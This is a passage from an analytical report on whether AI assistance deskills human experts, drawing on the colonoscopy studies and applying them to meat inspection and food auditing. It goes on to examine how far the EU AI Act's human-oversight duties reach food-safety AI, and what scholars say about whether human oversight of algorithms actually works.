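Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

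| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. After adjusting for the patient's sex, age group and reason for the examination, and for differences between doctors, the researchers put the odds of finding an adenoma at 0.69 times their earlier level. That would take the rate from 28.4 percent to about 21.5 percent, a slightly larger fall than before the adjustment.

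Even when using the AI, doctors did no better than they had before they started working with it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the unaided doctors in those trials may already have been detecting less than they used to.

Doctors still found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before, at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. The fall in the overall detection rate came mostly from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The rate for the 14 men went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be chance. If both groups had kept their old rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the women account for about 26 of those. Anything else that affected those five doctors that winter could therefore have changed the result a great deal.

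### What else changed that winter

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the AI was not the only change. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Records of how long they spent looking at the bowel wall would help to test this, but the researchers had none.

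Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later patients included more men and more people under sedation, both of which would normally raise the detection rate. But the later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower it. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of all patients.

Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. The researchers partly rely on the same premise to rule out the passage of time as an explanation, arguing that experienced doctors' skills would hardly change over such a short period. If so, it is hard to see how the AI could have eroded those skills either, and a change in attention seems more likely.

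A doctor quoted by The Hospitalist said his own detection rate might vary by 8 percent or more by chance in so small a dataset. That is a good reason to ignore the figures for individual doctors, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall across all 19.

The results with the AI on don't show whether working with it caused the fall in detection. If a busy winter had lowered everyone's detection rate and the AI had made up some of the loss, the table would look much the same. A fifth centre that never received the AI would have been more useful, because if its rate had fallen too, the AI would probably not have been the cause.

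The study is good evidence that unaided detection fell after the AI was introduced, but weak evidence that the AI caused the fall. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

### No decline in Norway or Japan

Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial with a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 mm or more.

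| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After adjustment, neither group's unaided rate changed significantly from the first phase to the last.

The trial could still have missed a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the adjusted result is compatible with a final rate from about 23 to 31 percent, so a fall of five points is possible. Among the less experienced doctors, three performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. That group's last phase also came well over a year after its first, so ordinary learning in between could have hidden some loss of skill.

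Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed between the countries because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. The two studies also counted different things. If the Polish doctors mainly missed very small adenomas, which would fit their steady detection rate for advanced ones, a count of larger polyps would not show the decline.

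Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years. They analysed 4,712 matched patients and found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived stayed good without it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. (It also describes the Polish fall as largest among less experienced doctors, although all 19 were highly experienced.)

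A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. They also found more large adenomas there. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors by marking trivial growths. Differences between the patients in the two sets of rooms could also explain the result, even though the researchers had matched them.

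### How a skill fades

Doctors' attention could change within weeks. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. In one of the published letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov describe such doctors as "looking for AI markings and not for polyps". This habit could carry over to days without AI and then fade once the AI is removed, which would fit both the Polish and Norwegian results.

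Loss of practice probably takes longer. Suppose an abattoir kills 8,000 pigs a day and 40 of them are diseased. An inspector who detects 80 percent of the diseased pigs unaided finds 32 a day. If a camera flags 38 of the 40, the inspector has only two left to find without a prompt, and those two are probably the least obvious.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, including emergencies. Emergencies take more skill than routine work, but operators get less practice because the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned the job by hand, which their successors would not have done. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending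 on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Some evidence for this comes from aviation. In *Flying the needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land less often, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The comparison can't separate the effect of the autopilot from the effect of landing less often. Steering an aircraft is also a different kind of skill from noticing an abscess.

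AI may also worsen the feedback inspectors get. An inspector who sees the camera's flag before he looks at the carcass never finds out whether he would have spotted the disease himself. If he gives his verdict first, the flag can show him what he missed, which could improve on the little feedback he gets from ordinary inspection.

Trainees might never acquire the skill. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that AI could stop them from learning to search systematically. The little evidence available is more encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality, but the study compared only six doctors, too few to settle the question.

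In another of the letters, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may just move their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

### Touch, smell and suspicion

For a meat inspector, those abilities include feeling a lump beneath a smooth surface and smelling that a carcass is abnormal, which a camera cannot do. If the abattoir moves him from the line to a monitor, he stops practising both. AI would not be the only cause of this lost practice, because the EU was already reducing how much inspectors handle carcasses.

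An auditor who works from AI summaries loses practice at noticing odd records. Her interviewing may suffer too, even though AI doesn't interview staff, because much of that skill is knowing what to ask. An auditor who rarely reads the original records will have fewer reasons to be suspicious. In the curry factory, the auditor went to the chiller and questioned the supervisor because she had noticed the matching handwriting.

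The Science Council's workshop and Ferguson's survey both recorded concern about losing skills. In a survey of American health workers described in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77 percent of physicians shared that concern. But the studies in Poland, Norway and Japan measured doctors looking at a screen, and they don't measure how quickly a meat inspector or auditor would lose skill. Even in medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

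### What it costs to stay in practice

An abattoir with ten inspectors that is about to install a camera should first test how well they work without it, because their skill may have changed once they have worked with it. Two vets could agree on the condition of a set of carcasses in photographs, and each inspector could then judge a share of the pictures. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the inspectors' average sensitivity from 80 to 70 percent, the abattoir needs roughly 290 judgements of diseased carcasses before the camera arrives and 290 after, or 29 per inspector each time. With as many healthy carcasses and ten seconds per picture, each test takes an inspector about ten minutes. Inspectors at an abattoir without a camera should take both tests too, to provide the comparison that the Polish study lacked.

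New inspectors should first learn to work without the camera. This recommendation rests mainly on expert opinion. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, which begins with basic competence in standard procedures. If a recruit works unaided for 12 weeks and a supervisor reviews her work for half an hour a day, the reviews take 30 hours in total.

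Regular unaided sessions are the most popular proposal. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend them, as do Levartovsky and Kopylov. The pilots' results suggest that recent practice helps. The Polish results fit the idea less well, because those doctors still did almost half their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived. If the AI did cause the fall, that unaided work didn't prevent it. Sessions therefore probably need to include feedback as well as practice.

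Practice sessions without AI can also harm patients. According to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at American veterans' hospitals that adopted AI. If the AI caused that rise, then for every 100 colonoscopies performed without it for practice, doctors would miss adenomas in about four patients that they would have found with it.

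An abattoir can avoid most of this harm by leaving the camera running but hiding its flags from the inspector. In half a shift, he would see 4,000 pigs, 20 of them diseased, and miss about four. A second inspector would then check the carcasses that the camera had flagged but the first inspector had passed. With the camera's accuracy from the earlier example, there would be about 120 of these, which would take an hour to check at 30 seconds each. The second inspector would catch nearly all of the four diseased pigs and show the first what he had missed.

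Finally, the abattoir could repeat the photograph test twice a year, once with the camera's marks and once without. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking the two results separately, because a good score with AI can hide a falling score without it. Planted test items would add a check during normal work.

| Measure | Staff time in this example |
|---|---|
| Preparing 580 photographs | About 20 hours, once |
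| Baseline test | Under 2 hours for all ten inspectors |
| Training before AI use | 30 hours per recruit |
| One unaided half-shift a month | 120 hours a year for all ten |
| Tests twice a year, with and without AI | About 7 hours a year for all ten |

This would take about 127 hours a year, or between three and four weeks of one person's time. Nobody knows whether half a shift a month is enough, so the abattoir should increase it if the unaided scores fall. Photographs can't test touch or smell, so inspectors would also need regular time at the side rail, handling doubtful carcasses and comparing their conclusions with a vet's.

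Staying in practice takes more time for auditors than for meat inspectors. In the earlier audit example, checking the source of every answer would take nearly 17 hours longer than checking a sample. If each auditor did one audit every three months entirely from the original records, she would need about 67 extra hours a year, more than five times as many as each meat inspector in the example.

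## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

No law specifically requires an abattoir to set aside time for its inspectors to practise both with and without AI. The closest is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk. Its oversight rules start to apply in December 2027 and, as currently worded, exclude nearly all the food systems described so far. Food authorities and certifiers could still use them as a model.

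### Five things an overseer must be able to do

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 mainly binds the provider. It must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and supply it in a way that enables the overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". If the Act covered a carcass camera, they would be roughly these:

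1. Understand what the camera can and can't do, and monitor it for faults. The provider would have to tell inspectors which lesions the camera often misses, and give them a way to notice a dirty lens, since the number of flags barely changes.
2. Remain aware of automation bias. The provider might put a warning in the manual or on the monitor.
3. Interpret the output correctly. An inspector who sees a score of 35 percent should know whether it is the chance of disease or only a number on the provider's own scale.
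4. Decide not to use the camera, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing a clearance also means getting the carcass back before it reaches the cutting room.
5. Intervene, or stop the system with a button or something similar so that it halts in a safe state. If inspectors rely on the camera and it stops while the line keeps moving, diseased carcasses may pass. A safe state would probably mean slowing or stopping the line too.

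The duty about automation bias is the weakest. A provider can comply by making people aware of the bias, even if those people still follow wrong advice, as trained doctors did in the Pakistani chatbot trial. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of awareness of it. They also criticise the law's focus on providers, because the setting in which people use a system can cause the bias too.

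Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop. It comes close only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. For other systems, oversight must suit the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. A mechanical arm that removes birds unless an inspector objects could therefore comply.

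### What the user of the system owes

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think using the system as instructed could be dangerous, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform workers before using such a system in their workplace.

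Article 26 covers evidence, skill and authority, but not time, the fourth condition for real oversight. "Support" could be read to include time, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. A provider could fill the gap in its instructions. If they allowed no more than 30 birds a minute per inspector, an abattoir running at 140 would be breaking the rule on following them. But a company that sells cameras to fast abattoirs has little commercial reason to set such a limit.

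Neither duty applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, and their safety components, under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
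| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

These dates do not depend on when the standards appear, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan for another extension. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. Under this exemption, the provider can keep selling new units of the same model.

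### Does the Act reach food inspection?

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. The system must be a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. The listed laws cover products such as machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and vehicles, but none of them is a food law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that the list is exhaustive.

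A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Critical infrastructure includes the supply of water but not food, so this area can cover software that keeps tap water safe but not software that keeps milk safe. The border control entries concern people, so they do not cover software that checks the documents for a shipment of prawns.

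**A restaurant-ranking tool** is almost certainly outside the high-risk class. It isn't part of a product, so only Annex III could cover it. The nearest entry is for systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess a person's risk of offending, whereas this tool predicts the condition of premises and officers use it to plan routine inspections. The Act's preamble also says that systems designed for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities are not law enforcement systems, and food inspection looks similar. Some doubt remains because breaking hygiene law can be a crime and a takeaway may be one person's business.

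A carcass camera is a closer case, because a missed disease can make people ill. Under the Act, a component can count as a safety component if its failure endangers health, even if it has another purpose. For example, the Commission says that software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently may be a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for quality control unrelated to safety, but that would not exclude a camera that looks for disease. The camera still falls outside the Act's rule on safety components, because meat safety law isn't listed in Annex I.

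The answer could change if the camera were built into a machine, because machinery law is on the list. That law requires outside assessment for some machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. A camera that stops a saw when a worker's hand comes near might qualify, but one that looks for abscesses probably would not. Even if the saw camera qualifies, Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to it directly, because the Omnibus has moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it must match include Article 14 but not Article 26, so an abattoir might no longer have a duty to appoint a competent overseer.

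A certification assistant that summarises audit records is not a safety component of a listed product, and Annex III has no entry for audits. Even if legislators added food certification, the assistant might still be exempt. The Act exempts listed systems that do only a preparatory task and pose no significant risk, which includes not materially influencing the decision. Summarising a chill log sounds preparatory, but misreading one temperature in it can determine whether a factory keeps its certificate.

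None of the three classifications depends on whether a person makes the final decision. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The food systems are not high-risk because legislators did not list food inspection as a high-risk use.

Some food safety AI that is not otherwise high-risk could become so if it is used to supervise staff, because Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour. An AI system that scored inspectors on how often they override the camera could therefore be high-risk even though the camera is not. Audit software might also become high-risk if a factory used it to find out which worker had made up temperature readings. According to the Commission's draft, the factory could also take on a provider's duties by changing the software's purpose.

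The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas. Adding food inspection would probably require the European Parliament and member states to amend the Act. For now, the part of the Act most relevant to food inspectors is its AI literacy duty, which covers all providers and deployers, not just those with high-risk systems. The Omnibus weakened this duty too. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

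### When the business is one person

Data protection law covers information about people, so it can protect a sole trader but not a restaurant company as such. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Moving a sole trader's takeaway up the inspection list probably isn't significant enough, since every food business must expect inspections, but automatically suspending his registration would be.

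Having a person merely confirm the result may not avoid the rule. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions than the EU does, but generally requires that people affected can contest a decision and have a human intervene. It treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

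### Can people do what the law expects?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They follow an algorithm's wrong advice, and they often make decisions worse when they override it. He argues that the policies also make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because they are based on the assumption that people can provide this oversight. An agency can then answer criticism of a bad model by pointing to the person who checks it. An abattoir could likewise tell its regulator that an inspector oversees the camera, even if he accepts most of its all-clear results without checking them.

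An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), supports the first part of Green's argument. About 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI that discriminated and others with recommendations from one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants prioritized their company's interests over fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

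The study measured fairness, not whether people notice physical defects. It is most relevant to tools that rank businesses, because bias may be invisible in a single recommendation. An officer who sees a low score for one home bakery can't tell from it whether the model gives low scores to home bakeries in general. The authority, rather than the individual officer, should examine many scores together to detect such a pattern.

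Other evidence is more favourable to overseers. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they could consider what the caller had told them. An auditor needs the original chill log, rather than only a summary, to have that advantage.

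Green's claim that oversight legitimises bad systems also applies less strongly to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on oversight alone. Providers of high-risk systems must meet separate requirements on accuracy, risk management and data, and Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain. Food-sector AI systems outside the high-risk class are not subject to these requirements, so a promise that a human stays in charge may be their main safeguard, which is the situation Green warns about.

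### Proof before use

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The authority could compare how many diseased carcasses a camera misses alone with how many the camera and an inspector miss together, at normal line speed. If adding the inspector did not reduce the number missed, the authority could not present the inspector as a safeguard. It would have to improve the arrangement, reject the camera, or argue openly that the camera was good enough alone.

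Small authorities could not afford to run this test for every tool. It could also keep a worse method in use, since nobody had to prove that unaided inspectors detect enough disease before they started work. The comparison should therefore include unaided inspection. A successful trial would also need repeating, because inspectors who check carefully during a trial may stop after seeing a camera be right for a year. With those changes, Green's proposal seems better than Article 14 for food inspection, because it would test whether oversight works before anyone relied on it.

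### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, describes another danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, accounts of operators' mistakes drew attention away from how the system had shaped what they could see and do.

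The curry factory's technical manager is in this position when she signs her twenty-third AI-written label report of the day. If someone with a soya allergy falls ill, her signature is easy to find, but there may be no record of the decision to double her workload after the software update.

Article 26 could make this worse by requiring a deployer to identify a competent overseer, who then becomes the obvious person to blame. But the Act puts its duties on providers and deployers rather than on the overseer personally, and they can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking them, with lower ceilings for small firms. Logs could also help the overseer if they recorded how many reports she had to check and how long she had for each. A factory that wants to assign responsibility fairly should keep those figures, even though its software is probably outside the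 Act.

### Distrusting the overseer

Johann Laux, who studies AI law at Oxford, suggests designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he distinguishes oversight in which a decision requires a person's action from oversight in which a person can correct a decision afterwards. An official whose approval every carcass needs provides the first kind, and one who can stop an automatic arm provides the second.

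Laux borrows six principles from democratic government: decisions need justification, mandates are temporary, groups decide together, institutions have limited powers, courts or other bodies can hold decision-makers to account, and the process is transparent. A food inspection authority could require a written reason for an override, rotate the system's overseers, and have someone outside the abattoir review their work.

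Certification already follows some of these principles by giving the audit, the review and the final decision to different people, although that helps little if they all rely on the same faulty summary. A poultry line moves too fast for a group to decide about each bird, so the principles would have to apply to the arrangement as a whole, for example by having a panel review a month of missed cases.

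### Testing whether oversight works

The official guidance is incomplete. The Commission's draft guidelines, which are not binding, cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the software company Secure Privacy. Separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements, including Articles 14 and 26, are still to come. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard that covers human oversight, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guideline on Article 14.

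*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes regulators' main choice as one between checklists and experiments. Checklists are cheap, but regulators who use them may approve oversight that doesn't work. Experiments can measure whether oversight works, but they cost more and their results depend on the setting.

A carcass camera could easily pass a checklist for human oversight if the manual lists its limitations, the monitor displays a warning that AI can be wrong, the inspector has a training certificate, and there is a red stop button. Suppose the provider then tests an inspector on 40 diseased carcasses that the camera has wrongly cleared. She catches 34 when each is on screen for ten seconds. At the abattoir, where the images pass at line speed, she catches 12. The checklist would give the same result in both tests because the camera,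 the training and the button are the same.

A regulator therefore needs results from the place where people use the system. The provider could test whether inspectors understand the display, and the deployer could measure how many planted errors they catch during a normal shift. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly want standards to draw on research into automation bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. The deployer would also have to repeat the test after a software update, a change in line speed or a cut in staff, any of which could invalidate the earlier result.
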